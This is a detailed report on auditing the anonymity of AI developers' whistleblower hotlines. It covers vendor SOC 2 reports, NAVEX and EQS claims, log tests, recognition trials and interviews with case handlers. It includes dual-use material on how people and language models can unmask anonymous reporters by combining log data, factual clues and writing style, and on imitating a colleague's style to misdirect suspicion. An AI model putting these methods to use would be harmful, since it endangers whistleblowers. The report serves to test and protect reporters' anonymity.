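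A SOC 2 examination can better address anonymity through the vendor's commitments. The accountants judge controls by whether they meet the vendor's objectives, which include its commitments to customers. The AICPA lists public statements, such as privacy notices, among the usual places for these commitments. One privacy criterion also covers whether the vendor collects personal information in line with its objectives, and a point of focus limits collection to what is necessary.

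If a vendor includes the privacy category and its system description says "We do not store the network address of anyone who files an anonymous report," the accountants have a reason to test that commitment. Without such a commitment, they could do everything the criteria require and never ask what the web server stores about reporters. If the vendor makes the promise only in its marketing, the developer can ask for it to be added to next year's SOC 2 description, which should be cheaper than a separate audit.

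The auditor also needs to check which edition of the criteria the accountants used. The hotline wording above comes from the 2020 text. EY (2022) explains that the AICPA later updated the points of focus without changing the criteria.

AICPA is now proposing a larger revision of the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it would combine overlapping criteria and add points of focus on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. None of the additions it lists concerns anonymous reporters. The new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027, so anyone who wants SOC 2 reports on hotlines to cover anonymity could suggest it now. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description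 Criteria* (2026) covers a parallel proposal on how vendors describe their systems.

### A clean report that leaves anonymity untested

The extract below is invented. It condenses a type 2 report on a hotline vendor, and the accountants found nothing wrong.

- Opinion: the design of the controls was suitable, and they operated effectively from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026.
- Category: security.
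- System: the case-management application and its database.
- Subcontractors outside the examination: the cloud host, the traffic-filtering service and the telephone carrier.
- Controls the customer must operate: approve investigators' accounts, choose the questions on the reporting form, and review notification settings.
- Test 14: we inspected approvals for 25 new staff accounts. No exceptions noted.
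- Test 22: we inspected the settings that keep web server logs for 365 days. No exceptions noted.

Web server logs normally include visitors' network addresses, so in Test 22 the accountants may have confirmed that the vendor keeps a year of those addresses. The report counts this result as a success, and the logs do help the vendor investigate a break-in. But a company that has told staff it cannot identify them urgently needs to find out whether the logs contain network addresses.

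The description of the system also leaves out the public form and the phone line, though it mentions the application that investigators use. The auditor has to ask whether the accountants examined the form or the phone line, because they may have tested how an investigator opens a case but not how a reporter creates one.

Leaving subcontractors out of the examination is common, and accountants call it the carve-out method. In this example, it excludes the places where an identifier is most likely to appear. The traffic-filtering service sees each visitor's address before the vendor does, and the telephone carrier handles the caller's number. The auditor needs separate evidence from both companies. A customer may not know who all the subcontractors are, as the fines on Italian hotline suppliers showed.

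The customer's controls have an equally large effect. The accountants assume the AI developer operates them properly, but don't visit the developer to check. If someone in Compliance made "office" and "team" compulsory questions on the form, an anonymity set of 4,000 could shrink to six without any change in the vendor's report. An auditor should therefore copy every customer control into a checklist, find the person responsible for it and test it at the developer.

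A result of "no exceptions" doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 25 accounts chosen at random all have proper approvals, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (A failure rate of *p* gives a clean sample with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.11.) If the accountants do find an exception, they may decide that it is too minor to change their opinion. An account that stayed open for two weeks after an employee left might be minor for the vendor's overall security, but it would matter for anonymity if the former employee could read the addresses of anonymous reporters. So the auditor has to read the individual tests as well as the opinion.

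Finally, the report covers a period that ended on September 30, 2026, so if the auditor reads it the following March, it doesn't cover the last five months. Vendors often fill the gap with a bridge letter, in which their management states that nothing important has changed. The accountants don't vouch for that letter. If the vendor changed hosting providers in November, the move could have created new logs that nobody outside the vendor has examined.

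A normal report can be narrow. CDCK (2024), the company behind the forum software Discourse, released a type 2 report for June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2024 that covers only the security category. That scope may be sensible for forum software, but a hotline vendor could buy a report with the same scope, and the accountants would not have examined the privacy criteria.

### What NAVEX and EQS Group claim

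Anthropic's vendor, NAVEX, sells a hotline product called EthicsPoint, and several organisations outside AI publish explanations of it for their staff. OpenAI's policy doesn't name a vendor, but it is almost certainly EQS Group. OpenAI links to a reporting page on the website where EQS Group presents its Integrity Line product, and NADA Germany, the national anti-doping agency, identifies EQS Group GmbH of Munich as the operator of the agency's own Integrity Line.

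The statements below are the vendors' claims, or their clients' accounts of them, and do not describe the settings that Anthropic or OpenAI chose.

NAVEX's main claim about network addresses, in its *Frequently asked questions* on a client's EthicsPoint site, is that it "does not generate or maintain any internal connection logs with IP addresses". Other clients describe the same product differently. Wake Forest University tells its staff that EthicsPoint "strips away Internet addresses", and George Washington University promises in its *Reporting and EthicsPoint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that NAVEX collects no identifiable information, including IP addresses.

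These are three different claims. A system that strips addresses must receive them first, so an auditor needs to know which machine removes them and whether anything before it keeps a copy. A company that keeps no internal logs might use an outside provider that does. A website must receive some network address to send a visitor a page, so "collects" presumably means "stores". The clients may have paraphrased NAVEX badly, but their staff have to rely on these sentences when deciding whether to report.

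On the same page, NAVEX suggests that people who feel uneasy about a work computer use one elsewhere, which is good advice. It cites the fact that fewer than 12% of reports come in during business hours as evidence that many people do this, but the evidence is weak because people take work laptops home. NAVEX also assures readers that an internet portal never identifies a visitor by screen name. This is true, but an employer would be looking for a network address or a device.

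Wake Forest University says that when someone reports by telephone, an interviewer asks for the same information as the web form and types the answers into EthicsPoint. The university promises these reports the same protection as written ones. That promise covers the typed report, but an auditor also has to ask about the caller's number and any recording. NAVEX Global advertises in-house call centres and dedicated lines in a product overview, which should at least reduce the number of companies that handle a call.

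It is harder to tell from NAVEX's public statements what it might disclose to a client. Its *Privacy Statement* offers people ways to manage and protect their information within the limits of the law, their rights and "your company's risk and compliance goals". The statement covers training and policy software as well as hotlines, and the phrase may be harmless, but an employer that wanted to know who had filed a report might well call that a compliance goal. An auditor should ask NAVEX to confirm in writing that a client's goals can never justify handing over an identifier.

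EQS Group makes broader claims. Its *Security* page for Integrity Line states that the system uses no tracking mechanisms and that EQS "can at no time access" the data of customers or their whistleblowers. Elsewhere, EQS Group promises not to log the personal data of visitors and whistleblowers, not to analyze the metadata of customer data, and to encrypt data in transit and in storage. It also says that its security management system is ISO 27001 certified, with regular internal and independent audits.

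If EQS stores no personal data about the visit, that would strongly support OpenAI's claim that it has "no way to access the metadata". But the vendor's claims need definitions too. Encryption could prevent EQS from reading a report but leave the connection log readable, since these are separate records. The security page also mentions a web application firewall that detects suspicious activity. A firewall normally has to process a visitor's address, and may record it when it raises an alert. The auditor should ask what triggers an alert, what the firewall stores when that happens, and whether a visitor using Tor or a VPN is more likely to trigger one.

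EQS Group advertises AI features that can transcribe voice reports and remove personal data from cases. Software can process a recording without any employee listening to it, so this doesn't contradict the claim that EQS has no access. But the recording has to be readable on the computers that transcribe it, so the auditor should find out whose they are and whether they keep the audio.

The same security page lists the Munich data centre's certificate for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, and the data centre runs on renewable electricity. Neither fact is relevant to a reporter's anonymity.

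### Further evidence to request

The vendor's documents leave some questions about the developer's own hotline unanswered, so the auditor should ask for evidence about it. A configuration export shows how the vendor has set it up, including compulsory questions, single sign-on, visitor statistics, attachment handling and retention periods. The auditor needs the history of changes as well as today's settings. If someone switched visitor statistics on for a week in May, for example, the promise of anonymity may have been false for anyone who reported that week.

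Log samples should come from every layer that a planted report passed through, such as the traffic filter, web server, application and telephone system. The vendor can delete the lines about other visitors but should leave the column headings, because a heading such as "client address" shows what the system records even if the values are blank. A sample that contains no trace of the planted report may come from the wrong server.

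In the contract, the auditor looks for a term that forbids the customer to ask for identifiers and obliges the vendor to refuse. A useful version would:

- cover requests from executives, lawyers and security staff as well as Compliance
- cover indirect help, such as confirming whether an address belongs to the company's office
- forbid the customer to switch on extra data collection for anonymous reports
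- require the vendor to tell the board's audit committee about any attempt
- continue after the contract ends, for as long as the vendor holds the data.

Such a term can't override a court order, and the developer and vendor could agree to change it. It is still worth having, because an executive would need the vendor's cooperation to bypass it and would leave a written record. If the vendor insists on an exception for threats to life, the developer should publish that exception alongside its promise of anonymity.

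The auditor next asks the vendor how many times any client has tried to learn who filed an anonymous report, who at the vendor decided how to respond, and what the vendor handed over. The vendor can leave out the clients' names. An answer of "none" could mean that no client tried or that the vendor didn't keep count, so the auditor should ask the support staff as well as the sales manager.

A planted request is a better test. With permission from the board's audit committee and a manager at the vendor, a tester with a normal administrator account asks the support desk for the network address behind a planted report. If the desk refuses, the tester tries again with a more urgent story, and then through the developer's lawyers. The vendor passes if it refuses and logs all three requests. If a support employee sends the address, the contract does little to protect reporters' anonymity.

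The auditor can do most of this only if the contract includes a right to audit. The GDPR helps with European data because it requires data-processing contracts to allow audits by the customer or an auditor it appoints, but vendors may try to meet this duty by sending their SOC 2 report. Before signing, when it has the most bargaining power, the developer should negotiate for the right to run planted tests, interview the vendor's administrators and see subcontractors' evidence.

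If the vendor won't open its systems to a client, it could hire accountants for an agreed-upon procedures engagement. AICPA explains that the accountants carry out the procedures the parties have specified and report the results without giving an opinion. The parties could specify, for example, a search of six named logs for the address behind each of ten planted reports.

### How VPN providers test a "no logs" promise

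Many virtual private network (VPN) providers promise not to log who visited which site, although they could, because their customers' internet traffic passes through their servers. Like a hotline vendor, they have to convince customers that a record doesn't exist, and some already pay accountants to examine that claim.

In late 2024, NordVPN hired Deloitte's Lithuanian firm to examine its no-logs policy. Deloitte worked under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. Over about a month, it interviewed employees and inspected server configurations and technical logs, covering standard servers and several specialised kinds. It concluded that the systems matched NordVPN's description of the policy.

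The report on NordVPN's no-logs promise is much closer to what an anonymity test needs than an ordinary SOC 2 report, because the accountants tested the promise itself. They had to look for the logs that NordVPN said it did not keep. In a general security examination, they might have checked only that existing logs were secure.

A similar report on a hotline vendor would have the same limits. Deloitte's conclusion applies only to the systems as it found them in those weeks, and it depends on the provider's definition of a log. A hotline vendor might define a log as a permanent record, which would exclude IP addresses that a firewall holds for 72 hours. A client could ask for an address within that time.

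A hotline vendor could buy the same kind of engagement and improve it by adding planted reports. But accountants who examine only the vendor won't see the AI developer's network logs.

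## Can readers recognise the author from the report itself?

A report that leaves no technical trace can still give its author away, because an investigator has to read it to act on it.

Suppose an anonymous report alleges that a team reran a dangerous-capability evaluation after a bad result and left the first run out of its published findings. If twelve people knew about the first run, the anonymity set is twelve before anyone has considered the wording. A reader can then narrow it further with several kinds of clue:

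- Clues of knowledge are facts that few people had, such as the score on the first run or a remark from a meeting. Gaps count too. If the report is precise up to Thursday and vague afterwards, its author may have left the project on Thursday.
- Clues of style are habits of writing, such as spelling, punctuation, pet phrases and the order in which someone sets out an argument.
- Clues of circumstance come from what the reader already knows about people. Someone argued with the team's manager last week, or complained about the same evaluation by name in the spring.

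Anyone with the project's membership list can use what the report shows its author knew to help identify them. Recognising the author's style takes a colleague who reads their documents every week, or a language model. Managers and HR staff are most likely to know about any argument the report mentions. An outside auditor would recognise almost nobody, so the test needs readers from inside the company.

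### How often peer reviewers guess right

The best evidence on whether people in small expert groups can recognise an anonymous author comes from academic peer review. In double-blind review, a journal or conference doesn't tell authors and reviewers each other's names, and researchers have often checked how well this works.

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,819 reviews from three conferences on software engineering and programming languages. Reviewers were asked to name any author they thought they could identify. Between 74% and 90% of reviews, depending on the conference, contained no correct guess. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that anonymisation is imperfect but fairly effective.

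The same data are less reassuring for a hotline. Reviewers who guessed named an author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and at least one of them correctly named an author for 44% of papers at one conference and 50% at another. A hotline report usually has several readers too, and the reporter is no longer anonymous if any one of them recognises who wrote it.

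Reviewers at one conference explained how they had guessed who wrote the papers. They cited the paper's topic 75 times, an obvious reference to earlier work, data or code 31 times, an earlier draft they had read 21 times and a talk three times. The reasons listed do not include writing style. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than others but were not clearly more accurate. Several times, the conference chairs heard a committee member admit to having been wrongly certain that a colleague had written a paper.

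Other results vary widely. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, an article about a Finnish medical journal, cites earlier studies in which reviewers recognised authors in up to 50% of cases, often because the authors cited themselves or the reviewers knew their work. In a survey cited by *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, 62% of reviewers could not identify authors whose names were hidden.

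These rates don't apply directly to a hotline. A paper is easier to recognise than a short complaint because it is long, cites its authors' earlier work and often has several authors, any of whom would count as a correct guess. But most reviewers don't share an office with the authors, read their messages every day or know whom they argued with. The reasons for the guesses apply better than the rates, and they suggest that, at least with human readers, reporters should worry more about the facts they include than about their punctuation.

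People can also be overconfident when they guess who wrote something. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked 20 graduate researchers to read the titles and abstracts of five papers each and divide their confidence among five possible authors from the same field. The researchers ranked the right author first 11% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, yet their average confidence was 49%. If their 100 answers were independent, random guessing would score 11% or lower only about 1% of the time, so something probably misled them, perhaps a tendency to pick famous names. They weren't the candidates' colleagues, so the result is weak evidence of how well an investigator would do, but an investigator could easily be as overconfident.

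### What language models can do

On the same task, an open language model from 2024 ranked the right author first 42% of the time. Newer models can identify an author without a list of candidates.

The most worrying results for AI developers come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing web access, a candidate list or writing samples. One test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

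A peer review is more like a hotline report than a paper is. One person writes it, criticising other people's technical work and expecting to stay anonymous. Reviewers also belong to the profession that AI developers hire their researchers from.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much the model already knew about the person. Desai and colleagues asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer in none of the reviews by people it rated 0, and in 76% of those by people it rated 3. In a smaller set, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers from 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four from 23% of theirs. A well-published safety researcher may therefore be easy to recognise from a report, while an unpublished new recruit is probably safe from this method.

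Fable 5.2 identified the author of 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites research in which statistical methods needed about 10,000 words of text to identify an author by style with high confidence. Few hotline reports are that long. But the paper also quotes a finding that people with a distinctive style and narrow interests are much easier to identify, and quite a few AI safety researchers fit that description.

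On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. A manager who ignored answers below that threshold would usually identify the right author, so the model's overall accuracy understates the danger to the people named in the remaining answers.

Models with web access can also identify an author from the facts alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in interviews, using transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted and then published. The researchers had no answer key, but they judged that the agent identified nine correctly and got two wrong. It named nobody for the rest. They also matched people's comments about films across different online communities. With the threshold set so that 90% of its matches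 were right, their method found 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Those profiles drew on more writing than a hotline report contains, but every extra fact in a report still gives a reader one more thing to match.

Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested a setting closer to a research department. They removed the names from 298 signed reviews and tried to match each one to a paper by the same person among a median of 414 candidates from the same field. Their method ranked the right paper first for 35% of reviews and in the top ten for 63%, compared with 0.5% and 5% by chance. The whole run cost $2.74 in model fees. With a stronger model for the last step, the method ranked the right paper first 56% of the time. These reviewers had signed their work and weren't trying to hide, but an employer has far more of each person's writing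 than one abstract and one reply to reviewers.

None of these experiments used short complaints by employees about their own company, so an auditor can't look up the answer and has to run a trial.

### Running a recognition trial

In a recognition trial, volunteers write planted reports, and readers who know what an investigator would know try to name who wrote each one. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* describes a similar test by official statisticians. Before publication, testers tried to find individuals in the real census data, because theoretical risk assessments alone often don't satisfy a court.

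For a recognition trial, each volunteer should write a false allegation about a real project they worked on, such as an invented missing sign-off on an evaluation. The planted reports used for tracing logs could describe a made-up checklist, but that would not work here, because nobody can recognise an author by their knowledge of something that never happened. The referee, who again keeps the record of who wrote each report, checks that no report accuses a real person. The referee also lists everyone who knew the true facts. The readers receive the reports in a separate folder marked as a trial, so that nobody opens a case. Telling them does no harm here, because they are meant to try as hard as they can to recognise each author.

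1. The auditor recruits volunteers from different teams, including some who publish a lot and some who never have. The readers don't learn who volunteered.
2. Each volunteer writes one report using the hotline's real form, at the length of a typical report, and tries to stay anonymous.
3. Several readers with different knowledge see each report, for example an HR investigator, a technical expert and a manager from the same area. They don't confer.
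4. Each reader gives a best guess and a probability, and marks the facts or phrases behind it. They do this first without a list of candidates, then with one.
5. The referee compares the results with chance.

Readers should state whether they would have named an author without being asked. Peer reviewers were usually right when they chose to guess, and a trial that requires an answer every time would make those guesses hard to tell apart from random ones.

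The list of candidates affects the result as much as the readers do. A blind guess is right 8% of the time with twelve names and 20% of the time with five. The other names also have to be plausible. When Gloire and Mitra drew the wrong candidates from a broad pool across many fields, their model's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. An auditor who padded the list with people in unrelated jobs, such as accountants, would overestimate how well readers can recognise the author.

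To check whether readers recognise the author from the topic or from the writing style, the referee can give one extra reader only a line about the report's topic. Desai and colleagues did this with 34 research papers. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. If the reader with one line does as well as the readers with the full report, the wording isn't giving the author away.

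A reader may also want to question other people about the report. The ICO's imagined intruder does this and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, may advertise for people who know more. In a trial, real enquiries would start rumours, so readers should put their questions to the referee, who answers as a well-informed colleague would.

The people who currently handle cases are the most realistic readers, but the trial would teach them how the volunteers write. Former investigators, or people who do the same job in another office, are a safer choice.

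The trial's main weakness is that the volunteers have no real grievance. Nobody will remember them objecting to the imaginary sign-off in a meeting, so the results understate the risk that circumstances will identify a real reporter. Auditors can partly fill this gap by asking handlers what they guessed about who wrote real reports.

### Adding a language model

The referee should also ask current language models to identify the author of every report, first from the text alone, then with a list of candidates, and finally with samples of each candidate's writing as well. The last round matters most for staff who have never published. An insider could assemble samples of their writing from years of chat messages and design documents.

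Almost any channel would look safe if auditors tested it with a weak model. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models, given only the candidates' names, identified the right author 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, not far above the 33% and 7% expected by chance.

Refusals can be just as misleading. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 online comments when Desai and colleagues used it through a coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the programming interface. The referee should count a refusal as a missing result, not as a failure to identify the author, and try again by another route. The referee should also use an account that contains nothing about the volunteers, because in an early run the coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person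 had written.

An auditor who collects samples of employees' writing is building the tool a company would need to unmask a reporter. Desai and colleagues offer a decent model for handling such material. Only one researcher, who had permission, could open the confidential conference reviews. The model providers received the text of each review but no names, the key stayed with the researcher, and the scoring was done locally. Most providers' terms ruled out training on the data, and for the remaining model the researchers used only hosts that retained no data.

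An auditor should test an AI developer's channel with another company's model or one running on an isolated machine. Testing OpenAI's channel with an OpenAI model, for example, could send the volunteers' samples to their own employer. Volunteers should choose their own samples and remove their colleagues' messages. The auditor should promise in writing never to compare the samples with a real report, and should delete them after the trial, along with any profiles the model has made. The company should get only overall results, because someone who is very easy to recognise may not want their manager to know. Volunteers can ask privately for their own results.

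Auditors should also take care over consent. *The role of author identities in peer review* describes a conference experiment in which the organisers told reviewers about it beforehand and let them decline, though none did. Employees may find it harder to refuse a test their boss supports, so an auditor should invite people to opt in and should not tell the company who declined.

### What a clean result supports

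Suppose the readers never name the right person in *n* independent trials. As with the 25 properly approved accounts in the example of a vendor's report, a clean result doesn't rule out a substantial rate. The same calculation gives a 95% upper bound, *p*, on the readers' true success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
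| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If readers fail to recognise the author in all 20 attempts, they might still be able to recognise up to about 14% of reporters. One correct answer in 20 would raise that upper limit to about 22%.

If the readers choose from a list, the auditor also has to allow for lucky guesses. With twelve candidates, people guessing at random would get none of 20 answers right about 18% of the time, and five or more right about 2% of the time. Five correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the readers recognised the writers, while two could easily be luck unless the readers had given convincing reasons.

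The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and an auditor who is short of volunteers will be tempted to break that assumption by having each one write several reports. For example, five people might write twelve reports each, for a total of 60. If the readers don't know how one of the five writes, they will probably fail on all twelve of that person's reports, so the last eleven failures add very little evidence. In the extreme case, the 60 reports are equivalent to five trials, and the bound is 45% instead of 5%.

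Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials. If each author writes *m* reports and the outcomes for the same author have a correlation of ρ, then *n* reports are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 reports, twelve per author and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about nine, and the bound is 28%. Reusing readers causes the same problem, since one person who judges 60 reports mostly tests that one person. Running a model repeatedly doesn't help either. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 about the same online comments five times, it was either right every time or wrong every time for 88% of them.

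The test is better if each volunteer contributes one report and the reports are shared among many readers. But few companies will find 299 volunteers, so most audits cannot establish a bound of 1%.

An average can also hide the people at greatest risk. At one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of all the guesses. A company with an average recognition rate of 5% might have a few employees whom readers always recognise. The auditor should report results separately for well-published researchers, although the bound will be looser because the group is smaller.

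### When clues combine

Even if a log search and a recognition trial each leave several possible authors, combining their results can identify the reporter. In the earlier timing example, the network log left three possible devices among 4,000 staff. Suppose that twelve people knew the facts in the report. If the reporter used a company device, and the other two visits had nothing to do with the project, the chance that the reporter's name is the only one on both lists is more than 99%.

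Identifying the reporter takes 12 bits of information. The log supplies about 10.4 bits and knowledge of the facts supplies about 8.4, so together they are more than enough.

Adding the bits is risky, though, because clues often overlap. For example, a manager may have just reminded the project team that the hotline exists, and several of them looked it up. Suppose the twelve are equally likely to have written the report, the author had an even chance of using a private phone, and exactly one of the twelve appears in the log. If each employee had a 1 in 2,000 chance of visiting the hotline in those fifteen minutes for some other reason, the probability that the visitor is the author is over 99%. If the manager's reminder raised that chance to 1 in 10 for people on the team, the probability falls to 50%, so an insider who hadn't heard about the reminder would feel almost certain but be wrong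 half the time.

Stylistic clues become more useful once other clues have shortened the list of possible authors, since a habit such as writing "whilst" can't identify one person among 4,000 but may well distinguish between the last two. However, combining clues can bring only a modest gain. Wang and Luo's method ranked the right paper first for 29% of reviews using content alone, 25% using style alone and 35% using both, so the two kinds of clue partly overlapped.

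The auditor can use a final round to measure the combined effect of a log search and the readers' guesses. The referee gives the readers a short list of the people a log search would not have ruled out, warns them that the author may not be on it, and asks again who wrote the report. The test should also include volunteers who used private phones.

### Does rewriting remove the clues?

Reporters may still be identifiable if they put their text through a language model first, or if the vendor passes on only a summary. When Wang and Luo had a model paraphrase their reviews into neutral academic English and ran their method again without adapting it, the information from style fell from 0.43 bits to 0.17, but the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. The right paper still came in the top ten for 50% of reviews, down from 63%.

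Desai and colleagues found a larger benefit for some texts. After a model rewrote the private peer reviews to disguise who had written them, the share that two other identification attempts got right fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, it fell only from 35% to 31%. A reporter would be sensible to accept that protection, but a company shouldn't describe the rewritten reports as anonymous.

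Summaries are no obvious improvement, because they keep the facts and drop the padding. Lermen and colleagues' method starts by having a model summarise each person's posts, then matches the summaries. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) conclude that clues in a text's meaning can still identify people after explicit identifiers are deleted. They found that differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

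In *Textwash* (2022), however, people tried to identify the individuals described in texts that software had anonymised, and generally could not. The exceptions were very famous people, whom readers recognised by combining small details with public knowledge. A reporter's colleagues are in much the same position as those readers, because they already know who ran which experiment and who was unhappy about it.

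The facts that identify the reporter are often the ones the investigator needs. "An evaluation this autumn had problems" would protect almost anyone, but nobody could investigate it. To measure this trade-off in the trial, the referee prepares an original, a rewritten and a summary version of each report, and gives each version to different readers. A technical expert then judges whether each version contains enough to start an investigation. If the summary halves the recognition rate and the expert judges it sufficient, the vendor should send the summary first and release the rest only when someone needs it.

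Rewriting can also direct suspicion at someone else. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write new comments in the style of online users it knew well and had already identified from their real comments. For 45% of those users, the model then attributed at least one imitation to the person imitated. Someone with a grudge could file a report in a colleague's style, so a company should never treat a match in style as proof of authorship.

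Staff at an AI developer who want to rewrite a report would naturally use the company's own assistant, which may save the draft under their name. The hotline's instructions should warn against this and suggest a model that runs on a private device.

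## What can interviews and surveys reveal about informal identification?

People who recognise the author of an anonymous report may never write the name down. Suppose a report about an unpublished evaluation result arrives on a Monday. The investigator thinks of someone who complained about the same evaluation in the spring. To check the facts, the investigator asks the team's manager who worked on it, and the manager becomes curious and asks two colleagues whether anyone has seemed unhappy lately. At Thursday's case meeting, someone says the author obviously left the project before the second run. By Friday, half a dozen people suspect the same person.

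This is informal identification, in which people work out who filed a report, or think they have, by guessing and talking. Nobody in this invented example opened a log or broke an access rule, so an access review would find nothing wrong. A recognition trial measures how often readers can name an author, but it doesn't show whether handlers do so in real cases or whom they tell, so the auditor has to ask the handlers.

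### Whom to interview, and what to ask

A handler might name a reporter when answering, so the interviewer should start by asking people not to say who they think filed any report, and not to describe a case closely enough for anyone to work it out. If someone gives a name anyway, the interviewer should leave it out of the notes and move on. The interviewer shouldn't record the conversation.

Questions about what people actually did work better than questions about the rules, since most handlers can recite the policy.

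| Interviewee | Sample question | What the auditor listens for |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | What do you do in the first hour after an anonymous report arrives? | Forwarding the full text when a summary would do |
| Investigator | When you ask a team for documents, what reason do you give? | A reason that tells the team someone has complained |
| HR | During an open case, has anyone asked you which employees are unhappy or about to leave? | Personnel gossip reaching the investigation |
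| Security | Has anyone asked you, even casually, whether you could find out who visited a website? | Requests that never became a ticket |
| Executive who receives summaries | When you finish reading a summary, do you usually have a person in mind? | Summaries with too much detail |
| Employee representative | Do colleagues tell you that people know who files reports? | The same complaint from several teams |

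A company without a union or works council may have no employee representative, and a few employees picked at random are a fair substitute.

The interviewer can then ask investigators in how many of their last ten anonymous cases they thought they knew who the reporter was, how often they told anybody, and how often they learned that they were right. The interviewer asks about telling others because a correct guess does far less damage if the investigator keeps it private than if the reporter's manager hears about it. If the company received only two anonymous reports last year, even a number could identify a case, so the interviewer should offer "never", "sometimes" and "usually" as answers instead.

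A questionnaire with ratings can't replace these conversations. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Levin (2026) studied a consulting firm whose staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, someone rated a theme favourably and then voiced a substantial concern about it. People also softened the concerns they raised. The interviews weren't about hotlines, but a case manager could easily rate a channel four out of five for anonymity and then describe a colleague trying to guess who made a report.

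Employees at an AI developer may also have reason to be careful with an outside auditor. Koch says that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. Another of the three says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissals, but staff who have read about them will probably want written permission before they talk. The auditor should get a letter from the board's audit committee that allows interviewees to answer freely, and should see each person without a manager or company lawyer present. It also helps to interview everyone in a role, or a random selection, so that a calendar entry with the auditor doesn't suggest that someone has complained.

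### Reaching past reporters

Auditors can ask handlers whether they guessed who a reporter was, and ask reporters what happened to them afterwards, such as a hint from a manager or a sudden change of project. Because the auditor doesn't know who the reporters are and shouldn't find out, the safest way to reach them is through the hotline's own message function, which OpenAI's investigators, for example, may already use to question anonymous reporters.

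Every reply means another login, so the auditor should contact reporters only about closed cases, and only once:

1. The vendor sends the same message on the same day to everyone who filed anonymously in a chosen period. The auditor sees neither the list nor the cases.
2. The message explains who is asking and that reporters are free to ignore it. It advises them to use a private phone on a mobile connection, and contains no links.
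3. It asks two or three questions with numbered answers, so that nobody has to supply a fresh sample of their writing. One might be: "Has anyone at the company said or done anything that made you think they knew you had filed a report?"
4. After a month or more, the vendor gives the auditor the totals and deletes the individual answers.

Reporters' replies must not go into the case file. An ordinary hotline would probably add them to the same thread that the investigator reads, and the investigator would learn from a "yes" that the reporter feels exposed. The auditor should test the routing with a planted case before contacting any real reporters.

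The people who reply will not be typical of all reporters. A reporter whom the company identified may have left, thrown away the password or stopped trusting messages from the hotline. Suppose 40 people filed anonymously and colleagues identified eight of them. If two of those eight reply, along with 16 of the other 32, the auditor will calculate a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. The bias could also go the other way, because people with a grievance may be more eager to answer. The auditor could not tell from the replies which had happened.

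Published cases have a different bias. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that only 13% of a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers had reported anonymously. They attribute this mainly to their sample, since a case may be more likely to become famous if the public knows the whistleblower's name. An auditor who interviewed only well-known whistleblowers would learn little about anonymous channels.

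The hotline's messages also exclude people who raised a concern some other way. AIWI reviewed the cases of six publicly named whistleblowers in AI. All six had tried internal channels before going outside their organizations. Some didn't reply when AIWI asked them for comments, even though their identities were already known.

Reporters can also be wrong about whether anyone identified them. A manager who has guessed correctly may give no sign of it, and a nervous reporter may read too much into a cancelled meeting. If a few reporters say they were identified, auditors have good reason to interview the handlers again, but those answers don't prove that anyone knew who the reporters were.

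### What GAO learned by asking the handlers

Auditors can also survey the people who handle reports. In June and July 2018, as part of its Defense Department audit, GAO surveyed all 108 employees of the department inspector general's office who directly handled whistleblower complaints, and 86 replied. GAO asked whether, since June 1, 2017, they had experienced or directly observed an avoidable disclosure, in which a colleague disclosed the identity of a complainant or other source to someone with no need to know. Fifteen of the 86 (17%) knew of at least one, and nine of those 15 knew of more than one.

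The office's own records covered six years and contained the eight substantiated breaches mentioned earlier, among 95,613 contacts. That is about one in 12,000.

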